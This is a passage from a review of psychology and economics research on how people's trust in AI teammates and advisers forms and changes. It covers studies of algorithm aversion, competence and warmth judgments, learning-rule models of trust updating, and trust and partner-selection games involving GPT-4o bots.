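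Research on advice has produced similar results. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which people followed identical advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm. Researchers call this algorithm appreciation, and its opposite algorithm aversion. Aversion tends to be stronger among experts in the subject, who have more confidence in their own judgment or that of their peers. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, people trusted suggestions from an AI more than suggestions from previous participants. That comparison favored the AI, because an anonymous participant has no obvious expertise. Georganta and Ulfert compared the AI with a qualified colleague, which is a harder test and closer to the situation of an AI joining a team at work.

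*Conceptualizing the Differences in Trust* cites studies from the 1990s and early 2000s in which people often trusted machine teammates less than human ones, even when the machine was more accurate.

### What the meta-analyses found

Studies disagree, so the average depends on which ones a review includes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging an AI would give a lower rating than one judging the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. They also found that the response varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI, and they argue that consumers' resistance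 is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people's response to AI depends on whether they think it is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Co-author Jackson Lu explained in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer the AI only if they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. A sales forecast meets both conditions, but a task that calls for sensitivity to one person fails the second, however accurate the AI is.

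According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and the results matched the prediction. Coders rated how capable people would consider the AI in each study and how much personal treatment the task needed. The coders were judging what participants might think, and the tasks also differed in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that changing an AI's perceived capability would change people's preference.

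Neither review settles how people respond to an AI teammate, because choosing who should recommend a film or forecast sales differs from sharing a job with an AI for an hour. *From Tools to Agents* combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and did treat AI as an agent as well as a tool. It too identified capability as one of the characteristics that affect acceptance.

### Competence, warmth and discomfort

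An early penalty may arise because people expect an AI to be less competent. The portfolio experiment gives this explanation little support, since participants had almost the same cognitive trust in the AI and the human when their skills were described identically. Participants expecting help with calculation even thought better of the AI. The main evidence for the explanation is that people in two-person teams had less cognitive trust in an AI teammate, but Georganta and Ulfert suggest that their participants may have expected too much of the AI and been disappointed. If so, the penalty arose only after the work began.

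Psychologists who study first impressions distinguish warmth, a judgment of someone's intentions, from competence, a judgment of their abilities. *Out of sync* cites two recent studies in which people commonly saw AI teammates as competent but lacking warmth. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023), 536 people each watched a video of one of eight AIs and imagined it joining a team they knew. Seven of the eight AIs scored higher on competence than on warmth. IBM's Watson had the highest competence score (4.38 out of 5) and one of the lowest warmth scores (3.11). The exception was Pepper, a friendly commercial robot.

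Perceived competence and warmth both predicted how welcome the AI would be. A competence rating one standard deviation higher went with an acceptance rating 0.45 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.35 for warmth. Competence was a much stronger predictor of whether people valued the AI's knowledge (0.58 against 0.24), which is unsurprising because the questions about its knowledge largely asked how expert it was. Harris-Watson and colleagues then had 185 people work with an AI called Vero, which a hidden person operated, and again found that both qualities mattered. They had no human newcomer for comparison, so their results show which AI teammates people welcome but not whether people welcome humans more.

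In a check on the deception, 23 of 198 otherwise attentive participants thought that Vero might be human, and most of the 23 had worked with an operator who could depart from the script. Alice's operator also talked with crews in real time, so some crews may have suspected the same.

Experiments that vary only the label give more direct evidence about warmth:

- Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies with 492 people, using a text version of an exercise designed to make strangers feel close. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human.
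- In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people judged the sender of a thank-you or an apology as less warm if a label said that AI had helped to write it. The label had no such effect on messages that bragged or blamed.
- *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a bias in judgments of literary style that depends on whether the judge credits the text to a human or an AI. It affects AI judges as well as people.

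The result for apologies may not be prejudice, because an apology is partly evidence that the sender cared enough to write it, and help from an AI weakens that evidence. People don't generally expect a boast to be sincere, so AI help does less to undermine it. The result of the closeness experiments is harder to defend as sound judgment, at least if the point was to have a good conversation, because the AI's side of the conversation was better than a human's until people learned they were talking to an AI.

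Small changes in presentation may reduce the warmth penalty. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes an experiment in which 298 people received advice from their romantic partner, an automated financial adviser, or the same kind of adviser named "Alex". They accepted Alex's advice as often as their partner's and trusted the nameless adviser less. Affective trust accounted for most of the difference. A name doesn't make advice more accurate, so adding one would also raise trust in a bad adviser and make people's trust less well calibrated.

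Discomfort at depending on a machine has the least support. In two-person teams, designers identified less with their team when the developer was an AI (4.66 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale), which Georganta and Ulfert interpret as a clash with the designers' human identity. But people can identify less with a team without disliking dependence on one of its members. Participants in the games of Dvorak and colleagues handed ChatGPT about 40% of the decisions they could delegate, even though they mistrusted it when someone else delegated to it. The Carnegie Mellon participants also deferred more to an AI. Discomfort may matter more when the stakes are high. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people resisted algorithms more for high-risk decisions, whereas a feature of an imaginary fitness app puts nobody at risk.

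### Where the evidence for a penalty is strong

The evidence for an early penalty is strongest in one-off interactions where an AI openly decides for another person and the partners' interests partly conflict. Dvorak and colleagues found the penalty in every game, using a large sample, real payments and preregistered hypotheses. The evidence is also good for judgments of warmth and goodwill, where the studies of the portfolio, the closeness exercise and the messages of thanks all found a human advantage. It is less certain that each of these gaps is a bias, because an AI may actually lack the qualities people find missing in it.

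The evidence that people generally rate AI teammates as less competent at analytic work is weak. People often start out trusting an AI more at calculation, and in chess and truss design they relied on it more. If a team brings in an AI to forecast sales, the risk that colleagues will accept everything it produces is at least as much of a concern as the risk that they will underrate it.

The evidence on live teams is mixed and comes from few experiments. Pairs showed a penalty of about a third of a standard deviation, though some of it may reflect how people behaved after reading the label. Teams of three showed no significant penalty, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Most participants had never worked with an AI teammate, and Georganta and Ulfert point out that each may have imagined something different. People who now use AI every day have firmer expectations and may not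 show the same gap.

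## How could experience correct a wrong first impression?

If people rate an AI teammate too low because they misjudge how well it performs, watching it work should correct them. Psychologists describe this correction as a learning curve, in which each result moves a person's expectation towards the partner's real success rate. This account also predicts how fast a wrong impression should fade and when it will last.

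### The updating rule

Let *V* be the success rate a person expects from a partner, between 0 and 1. The partner finishes a task, and the outcome *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The person then revises the expectation:

*V*(next) = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*).

The term *r* − *V* is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. The learning rate *a*, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the person adds to *V*. Someone with a learning rate of 0 never changes their expectation, and someone with a learning rate of 1 expects each result to repeat the last. Rescorla and Wagner published the rule in 1972 as a theory of how animals learn to associate events. Researchers now use it to model trust, including how children learn whether a partner is trustworthy (*Trusting Wisely?*).

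Suppose a partner succeeds 80% of the time, the person expects 40%, and *a* is 0.2. A success on the first task raises the expectation to 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. A failure lowers it to 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32. Because successes are four times as common, the average after one task is 0.48. Each outcome removes, on average, a fifth of the remaining error, so after *n* outcomes the average expectation is

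0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ.

That gives about 0.67 after 5 outcomes and 0.76 after 10.

These figures are averages over many people. With a constant learning rate, one person's expectation keeps changing. An expectation of 0.80 drops to 0.64 after a failure and rises only to 0.84 after a success. In the long run, it fluctuates around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

If the person starts at 0.95 instead, the same rule lowers trust to about 0.85 after 5 outcomes and 0.82 after 10. Learning could therefore partly explain a drop in trust like the one Stack Overflow found among programmers in 2025, even if the AI tools had not gotten worse.

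### Counting successes and failures

The Bayesian version treats a first impression as if it came from a number of earlier tasks. A person who starts with an imagined record of 2 successes and 3 failures expects a success rate of 2/5, or 0.40. After 10 real tasks with 8 successes, the combined record is 10 successes in 15 tasks, and the expected rate is 0.67. After 100 real tasks with 80 successes, the expected rate is 82/105, or 0.78.

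An imagined record of 20 successes and 30 failures also gives a rating of 0.40, but the same 10 real tasks raise the rating only to 28/60, or 0.47. Two people can therefore give an AI the same low rating on the first day but need very different amounts of experience to correct it.

Counting is equivalent to using the updating rule with a shrinking learning rate. If the record holds *n* tasks, real and imagined, the learning rate for the next outcome is 1/(*n* + 1). For the person who started with 5 imagined tasks, the rate is 1/6 for the first real outcome and 1/16 for the eleventh. Later outcomes therefore have less effect than early ones, so the expectation stabilizes.

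Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, added weights to the counting. In their model each success adds *w*ₛ to the success total and each failure adds *w*f to the failure total. With a partner whose true success rate is *p*, the expectation eventually settles at

*p* *w*ₛ / (*p* *w*ₛ + (1 − *p*) *w*f).

With equal weights this equals *p*, so the person ends up right whatever they believed at the start.

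### When failures count for more

Negativity bias is the tendency of a failure to lower trust by more than a success raises it. In the updating rule, it means a higher learning rate for failures than for successes. Suppose the rates are 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for failures, and the partner again succeeds 80% of the time. The expectation stops changing, on average, when the usual rise balances the usual fall:

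0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − *V*) = 0.2 × 0.3 × *V*.

The solution is *V* = 0.08/0.14, or about 0.57. Guo and Yang's formula gives the same answer when failures have three times the weight of successes. Even after a thousand tasks, this person will expect a partner that succeeds 80% of the time to succeed only about 57% of the time. For the person to expect 80%, the partner would have to succeed about 92% of the time.

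This would not necessarily leave a bias against AI. Someone who applied the same two rates to an equally good human colleague would also expect 57%, so they would rate the two alike. A gap lasts only if the person judges an AI's failures more harshly than a human's.

### When people avoid the partner they doubt

Someone who learns only about the partners they choose will not reassess a partner they avoid. Suppose a person correctly expects a human colleague to succeed 60% of the time, but expects only 40% from an AI that would succeed 80% of the time. If the person always picks the partner with the higher expectation, the AI never gets a task, and the person's expectation of it, *V*, stays at 0.40. Over 100 tasks, the person gets about 60 successes instead of 80. This is selective sampling, and the resulting avoidance is often called the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on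 a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) used this mechanism to explain impressions of other people. A bad experience makes further contact less likely, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. Someone who thinks too highly of another person keeps meeting them and learns otherwise. Bad impressions should therefore be more likely to change when people meet often. The participants in the spacecraft experiment could not avoid Alice, the supposed AI on their crew, so any initial bias had a better chance of fading than it would in an office where people pick their own helpers.

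The person in the example keeps avoiding the AI only if their opinion of the human colleague is fixed. If they update it with a learning rate of 0.2, two failures lower their expectation of the colleague from 0.60 to 0.48 and then to 0.38, just below the AI's 0.40. The person then tries the AI. If it succeeds, their expectation of it rises to 0.52, and they stop choosing the colleague.

Most people also don't pick the apparently better partner every time. A common model makes the chance of choosing the AI

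1 / (1 + e^(*β*(*V*(human) − *V*(AI)))),

where a larger *β* means that the person sticks more closely to the partner with the higher expectation. With *β* = 10 and expectations of 0.60 and 0.40, the person chooses the AI about 12% of the time. If its first task succeeds, that rises to 31%. If it fails, it drops to 6%, so one unlucky start roughly halves the AI's chance of a second look. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports that this combination of an updating rule and a choice rule is enough to trap learners in a safe option when a risky one would serve them better. The trap is worse when the learning rate is high or people rarely explore.

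*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether free choice corrects a false impression. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer chose the bag for the first 16 draws, taking 12 from one and 4 from the other, which led people to associate the bag they saw more often with the more common colour. They then made 84 draws of their own. The researchers measured the false impression as the difference between the two bags' estimated chances of giving the common colour, which should have been zero.

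In the first experiment, 300 people earned points by drawing one colour. Among those who won on three draws out of four, the false difference shrank from 10 percentage points to 4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, 301 people tried to avoid losing points. The difference shrank from 14 percentage points to 1 where losses were frequent, but only from 9 to 7 where they were rare (P = 0.003). When the favoured bag rarely causes a loss, people have little reason to check the other one, and a team with a reliable human colleague may have just as little reason to try an AI.

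The lasting difference was small, though. The results are also only weak evidence that avoiding losses matters more than pursuing gains, because the remaining differences of 4 and 7 points are about one standard error apart.

People might correct a wrong first impression if they saw how the partner they did not choose would have done. But *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two experiments, with 20 people each, in which participants tended to discard information suggesting that they had made a mistake, even when they could see what the other option would have given them. Telling someone that the AI would have got the task right may therefore teach them less than it should.

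The table gives the average expectation of a partner that succeeds 80% of the time.

| How the person learns | Start | After 5 outcomes | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Learning rate 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Counting, from 2 successes and 3 failures | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Rates of 0.1 for successes and 0.3 for failures | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
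| Never chooses the partner | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### How trust moves from one task to the next

Researchers studied how trust in machines changes long before current AI systems existed. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, trace the first study centred on trust in automation to Muir, who in 1987 proposed a dynamic model for matching people's reliance on a decision aid to what it could do. In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray modelled trust as a function of its previous level, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred.

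Later research has found negativity bias and two other regularities, continuity and stabilisation. Continuity means that trust after one task stays close to trust after the previous task. Stabilisation means that trust changes less and less as people keep working with the same system.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, found three patterns in how trust changed among 50 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists checked pictures of filled prescriptions with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. After each picture, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. Each rating correlated strongly with the one just before it and less with older ones. A correct call by the AI raised trust by about 3 points, while an error lowered it by about 16. Each further error lowered trust by about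 0.4 points less than the last, and the gains from correct calls also shrank.

The shrinking effects of both successes and failures favour the counting model over a constant learning rate. With constant rates, a fall in trust means that later failures lower trust by less but later successes raise it by more, because it has more room to rise. Both effects can shrink together only if the person is learning less from each result.

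The gap between 3 and 16 is weaker evidence for negativity bias than it seems, because the updating rule produces a gap like this even when the learning rates are equal. Someone who expects 79% is much more surprised by a failure than by a success, so a failure moves their expectation 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8, times as far. The pharmacists' ratio was about 5.3, so they may have given failures some extra weight, but not five times as much.

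Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found a similar pattern. Each of their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen. After they chose, an automated aid recommended an answer, and they chose again and learned whether they were right. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When people were wrong both times, a correct recommendation raised their trust by 1.6 points out of 100 and a wrong one lowered it by 4.2. When they were right both times, a correct recommendation raised it by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7.

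Those ratios are 2.6 and 3.1. Average trust across the three groups was about 71 at the end, and at that level equal learning rates give a ratio of about 2.4. Most of the difference therefore comes from the size of the surprise.

Trust ended at 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then, and a rating of 57 means an expected success rate of 57%, Guo and Yang's formula implies that a failure counted roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. Both assumptions are shaky, because trust may not settle within 40 tasks and a trust rating is not a forecast. Still, the ratings suggest a milder bias than the factor of three in the worked example, and therefore a smaller lasting error.

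Guo and Yang provide better evidence, because their model accounts for how much a person already trusts the system. They fitted it to ratings from 39 people who worked through 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones, and found that failures generally affected trust more than successes did. When they predicted each participant's trust using the others' data and occasional ratings from that participant, the typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model.

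None of these systems had its own role in a team, and none of the experiments included a human partner. The experiments support the general shape of the learning curve but can't show whether people learn about an AI teammate the same way they learn about a human one.

### People who learn slowly or not at all

Some people barely change their minds, which averages don't show. Four of the 39 people in the drone experiment reported very low trust almost throughout. Guo and Yang call such people "disbelievers" and distinguish them from "oscillators", whose trust swings widely, and from people whose trust changes much as the model predicts. The updating rule can describe a disbeliever only as someone with a learning rate close to zero, which doesn't explain why their trust barely changes.

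*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) looks more closely at how learners and non-learners differ. In the study, 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial they saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, guessed whether the answer was right, and learned whether they had guessed correctly. For some participants the AI was overconfident or underconfident. For one group it was more often right when it reported low confidence.

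People improved in every condition. With a normal confidence signal, their guesses were right 62% of the time in the first ten trials and 86% in the last ten. With the reversed signal, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people in that condition never learned the pattern well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Learners and non-learners began with similar beliefs, so how fast people learned determined who ended up right. The fitted learning rate for how to read the signal after a wrong answer was 0.50 among learners and 0.015 among non-learners.

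Li and Steyvers also found that the weight people give to an AI's failures depends on whether it is overconfident or underconfident. With an overconfident AI, people's general trust had a higher learning rate after errors (0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). With an underconfident AI, the order reversed, with 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. These rates are on a different scale from the 0.2 in the worked example. They suggest that people learn more from whichever result is more informative, and that the extra weight on failures is not a fixed trait. An AI that performs better than it claims could therefore win trust quickly.

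The spacecraft experiment fits the learning account only if its participants learned slowly, because they flew 45 trials before they first rated Alice. With a learning rate of 0.2 per trial, a mistaken expectation would have vanished long before those ratings. A rate of 0.02 would have left about 40% of the original error after session 1 and 7% after session 3, which matches the reported pattern better. Alternatively, people may learn from a session as a whole, or the low first ratings may not have come from a mistaken belief about skill.

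### The repeated trust game

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) directly compares how people learn about AI and human partners. In the study, 148 people played a repeated trust game, with 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. A program decided whether each partner returned the money, with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, so any difference in how participants treated AI and human partners was due to the labels.

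Tan and colleagues found no initial bias, as people invested as readily in AI partners as in human ones. With experience, they invested more in the AI. After losing money, they were less likely to stop investing if the partner was an AI, but after a good result they treated both alike. The researchers fitted a learning model and found a lower learning rate for an AI's failures than for a human's, but no significant difference in the learning rate for successes or in the starting expectation.

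Experience can make a person expect different return rates from partners who are equally reliable, as an example with invented rates shows. A human and an AI each return the money half the time, and the person starts out expecting 50% from each. The person's learning rate for successes is 0.2 with both partners, but the learning rate for failures is 0.3 with the human and 0.15 with the AI. The expectations then settle at 40% for the human and 57% for the AI.

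Higher trust in the AI was not necessarily better calibrated. Participants' investment in human partners fell faster when those partners returned money less often, but the return rate of AI partners did not significantly change how investment in them developed. Tan and colleagues describe people as more tolerant of an AI that does not cooperate. Participants may also have paid less attention to what the AI did. Their choices with AI partners were less closely tied to their expectations, which Tan and colleagues interpret as exploration but could also reflect inattention.

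In the one-off trust game of Dvorak and colleagues, by contrast, people trusted ChatGPT less than a human from the start. This may be because ChatGPT was deciding for a real person in that game.

In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, a parallel experiment with human partners, experience in a repeated trust game reduced an ethnic bias in whom people trusted. The researchers modelled each participant's expected chance that a partner would return the money, starting from the participant's own ratings of how trustworthy such partners were. A bias that begins as an expectation can therefore shrink through the same kind of learning that favoured the AI in Tan and colleagues' game.

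### Leaning towards a partner before weighing the evidence

A person may also lean towards one partner before considering the task. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) tried to separate this starting bias from the speed at which people gather evidence. They asked 102 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI or a human in 30 imaginary situations, some calling for facts and others for personal guidance.

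Their model treats a decision as a point that moves between two boundaries, one for each choice, as the person thinks. The starting point represents any lean before thinking begins, and the drift rate is the speed and direction in which the evidence moves the point. The estimated starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral. The drift was towards the AI for factual questions (−1.26) and towards the human for personal ones (0.70). The students' preferences therefore seemed to depend on the question rather than on a general lean against AI.

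The "evidence" in this model builds up over a few seconds within one choice, whereas the updating rule describes learning over many encounters. The students never found out whether either adviser was right, so the experiment can't show how experience changes a starting bias. The AI also always appeared on the left of the screen and the human on the right, so a preference for one side could be mistaken for a preference for one adviser.

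van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used a related model and reached a different explanation. People looked at X-rays and accepted or rejected advice on whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, with 46 participants, they took about 90 milliseconds longer when the advice supposedly came from an AI rather than from other participants, but they agreed with it about as often. The model attributed the delay to caution, meaning that people wanted more evidence before deciding. Starting preferences and the speed of gathering evidence did not differ. The extra caution remained in a second experiment where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

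Neither study found much initial bias against AI, but they disagree about what makes people treat it differently. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since choosing whom to ask is different from judging advice already on the screen. Caution hinders learning less than avoidance does, because someone who checks an AI's work slowly still sees the work and can find out how good it is.

### What the rule leaves out

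The updating rule changes only what a person expects, so it cannot remove a preference that does not depend on results. Ben, in the earlier example, could learn the AI's success rate exactly and still choose the human.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, show how beliefs and preferences might combine. They compared a New York Times advice columnist's answers to moral dilemmas with GPT-4's. In a group that had not seen any advice, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert. The share favouring the human's answer was 53.2% in a second group, which read both answers with the sources named, and 46.3% in a third, which read them without the sources.

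The drop of about 19 points between the first two groups suggests that seeing the AI's work corrects a good deal of doubt, although the question also changed from whose advice people would prefer to which answer was more useful. The 7-point gap between the second and third groups is how much the label still counted against the AI once people could judge the work themselves.

The rule also needs a clear outcome for the partner, which teams rarely provide because a shared result does not show who caused it. In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, participants were told only whether their own final answer was right, and their trust in the aid depended partly on that. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell by 5.0 points when they followed it and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 when they kept their own correct choice. After a correct recommendation, trust rose by 1.9 points when their first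 choice had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. An AI teammate may therefore lose trust for a team failure it did not cause, and gain little for correct advice the team did not need.

Finally, both versions of the rule have problems when a partner changes between sessions. Guo and Yang assume that the partner's ability stays constant, which is doubtful for an AI that stores what it learns or that its developer updates. Suppose an AI succeeds 60% of the time for 50 tasks and then improves to 80%. Someone who counts every result equally, and starts as if they had already seen 2 successes and 3 failures, expects a success rate of 58% before the change and only 62% ten tasks after it. Someone with a constant learning rate of 0.2 goes from 60% to 78% in the same ten tasks, but their expectation also drops sharply after every failure.

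## When do people come to prefer the AI partner?

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an economic game with human and AI partners. When icons showed which partners were AI, participants avoided them in the opening rounds but favoured them by the second half.

### The partner-selection game

The game adds competition to the trust game. Each round has one selector and two candidates. The selector starts with 10 points, sends the candidates a question, such as how many points they would give back, and reads their replies. The selector then hands all 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. The game triples the points handed over, so the chosen candidate has 30 and can return any number. An even split would give them 15 each. The selector gains by investing only if the candidate returns more than 10.

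Both candidates decide how much they would return before they know whom the selector chose. The selector guesses both amounts, and then the game reveals them. A selector who always picks humans therefore still sees what a bot would have returned, which avoids the problem of selective sampling.

Across three studies, 975 participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates, keeping the same role throughout. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots run by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told the bots the rules but gave them no strategy and no information about earlier rounds. The computer drew new trios each round and never repeated one, so selectors could learn what bots were generally like but could not build a relationship with any particular bot.

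The bots were generous, returning 19.1 points on average in the first study, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. They also kept their promises, while humans tended to return less than they had promised, especially in later rounds. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to other language models, and all but one small model returned more than people did.

### When selectors could not tell bots from people

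In the first study, selectors did not know that some candidates were bots. When they invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half (P = 0.32). The bots paid much better, so selectors who learned to spot them should have chosen them more and more. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), a conference paper by Jiang and colleagues, reports this study and the second one.

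Selectors could have used message length as a clue, because the bots' messages averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48. In every mixed condition of the three studies, selectors would have earned more by always picking the candidate with the longer message. They showed no preference for longer messages.

Selectors in mixed groups expected about 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.052). They underestimated the bots by more than 5 points. Their expectations of humans were about right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points and the humans returned 9.7. In groups with only human candidates, selectors' expectations stayed close to the actual returns. Selectors in mixed groups apparently gave humans credit for what the bots had done.

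Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation with an extended version of the updating rule, in which an outcome can change expectations of both kinds of partner. Suppose the selector chooses a bot, which returns *R* points. Let *B*(bot) and *B*(human) be the returns the selector expects from each kind of candidate. Then

*B*(bot, next) = *B*(bot) + *a*(*R* − *B*(bot))

*B*(human, next) = *B*(human) + *c*(*R* − *B*(bot)).

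The rate *a* measures ordinary learning, and *c* measures misattribution, which is how much a surprise from a bot changes what the selector expects from people. The full model has two more rates, which measure the same two effects in rounds where the selector chose a human.

In an example with invented rates, a selector expects 12 points from everyone, and all four rates are 0.2. A bot returns 19, which raises both expectations to 13.4. A human then returns 11, which lowers both to about 12.9. If the rates for misattribution were zero, the selector would expect 13.4 from bots and 11.8 from humans. In the long run, a selector who blends the two and chooses them equally often will expect about 15 from everyone, which is 4 points too low for bots and 4 too high for humans.

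In the groups without labels, the fitted misattribution rates were above zero in both directions, and the full model predicted selectors' expectations no better than a simpler one with a single expectation for all candidates. In the groups with labels, the full model predicted them better, and disappointments with humans hardly affected expectations of bots. The model assumes that selectors learned only from the candidate they chose, although the game showed them both returns, so it can't show how much they learned from the other candidate.

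### What happened when icons identified the bots

In the second study, icons marked each candidate as a bot or a human in half of the 30 groups. The researchers told everyone that some of the candidates might be bots. The table gives the results for the groups with icons.

| Measure | Bots | Humans | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices, rounds 1 and 2 | 36% | 53% | 0.038 |
| Share of choices, rounds 6 to 10 | 54% | 39% | 0.045 |
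| Return selectors expected, rounds 1 and 2 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.086 |
| Return selectors expected, round 10 | 18.2 | 13.4 | below 0.001 |
| Actual return, average of all rounds | 19.2 | 12.2 | below 0.001 |

In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points. The change in preference was larger than the change in the shares, because about four in nine random draws from five bots and five humans produce two candidates of the same kind. If selectors invested equally often regardless of the pair, they chose the bot in about 33% of mixed pairs at first and about 65% later.

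Both P values for the choices are close to 0.05, and a change between periods needs its own test. The published figures allow a rough one. Bots started 17 percentage points behind (standard error about 7.4) and finished 15 ahead (standard error about 6.8). In the worst case, with the errors in the two estimates perfectly negatively correlated, the standard error of the 32-point change would be the sum of the two, about 14.2, and the change would still be significant (P of about 0.04). This is better evidence of a shift than the spacecraft experiment provides, because the gap reversed here and only became non-significant there.

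The third study repeated the comparison over 18 rounds with 300 new participants and found the same pattern: selectors avoided bots early on but later came to prefer them. Even without icons, selectors chose bots more often than humans in the second half, by 50% to 41% (P = 0.008). But they also became more likely to keep their points, especially those whose predictions were least accurate. With icons, selectors who stopped choosing humans switched to bots instead.

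### Why selectors avoided partners they expected to pay more

In the first two rounds, selectors in the groups with icons expected bots to return as much as humans, if not more, yet they chose humans more often. Low expectations about average returns therefore cannot explain why they avoided bots early on.

It looks more like Ben's preference, in the earlier example, for working with people even when the results are somewhat worse. Uncertainty is another possible explanation. A selector who expects 13.7 points from a bot may think it could return anything from 0 to 30, and may feel surer of getting about 12 from a person. The selectors gave only one number for each candidate, so we can't tell how confident they were. The distinction matters because the bots' steady payments would quickly reduce uncertainty, but not necessarily a preference for people.

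Selectors also underestimated the bots by about 5 points from the start. They were therefore both mistaken about the bots and reluctant to choose them beyond what that mistake explains, and the experiment shows only that their beliefs improved. At the beginning, they expected 1.6 more points from bots than from humans, and by the final round they expected 4.8 more. A selector who always needed to expect at least 3 more points from a bot before choosing it would have switched too.

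Jiang and colleagues checked for a separate reluctance to choose bots in the first study, which had no icons. When a selector expected the same from a bot and a human, whether a candidate was a bot had no significant effect on the choice (P = 0.79). The icons therefore seem to have triggered the reluctance, rather than the way bots write. The same analysis of the later rounds with icons would show whether the reluctance wore off.

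Human candidates may also have driven selectors away. In the second study, they made up for being chosen less often in the later rounds by returning fewer points when they were chosen. Selectors chose humans more in groups where humans returned more (r = 0.62, P = 0.014), though Jiang and colleagues note that either could have influenced the other. Some of the shift towards bots may therefore be a fair response to people who had become worse partners. In the longer third study, returning less did not make up for being chosen less often, and human candidates earned less in the second half.

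### What made the learning possible

The bots' advantage was about 7 points, which is large in a game where a person who refused to invest kept 10, so selectors did not need many rounds to notice it. Colleagues comparing a competent human analyst with a competent AI analyst would have a much smaller difference to detect, and a few chance failures could hide it.

The bots were also alike. They all ran on one model and, despite their 100 invented personalities, varied less in what they returned than people did, so a selector who had met three of them had a good idea of how a fourth would behave. At work, experience with one AI agent may be a poor guide to the next if it comes from another developer or does another job, and lumping them together would be the same kind of mistake as confusing bots with people.

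Selectors immediately saw full results for both candidates, in points. Icons let them match each result to the right kind of partner. On average, selectors with icons earned 2.7 points a round less than the best available choice would have earned them, compared with 3.9 for those without icons (P = 0.025). But in the last round, selectors with icons still expected 1.8 points less from bots than the bots returned (P = 0.003).

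People can also come to prefer AI even when it hasn't earned it, as in Tan and colleagues' repeated trust game, where people forgave AI failures more readily. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the people choosing partners had good reason to switch to bots, because the bots paid them more.

### What happens when people don't see the results

Jiang and colleagues showed every selector the results and varied only the icons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the outcome feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them by text with an AI adviser. The researchers secretly told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half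 the time. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much that record influenced participants.

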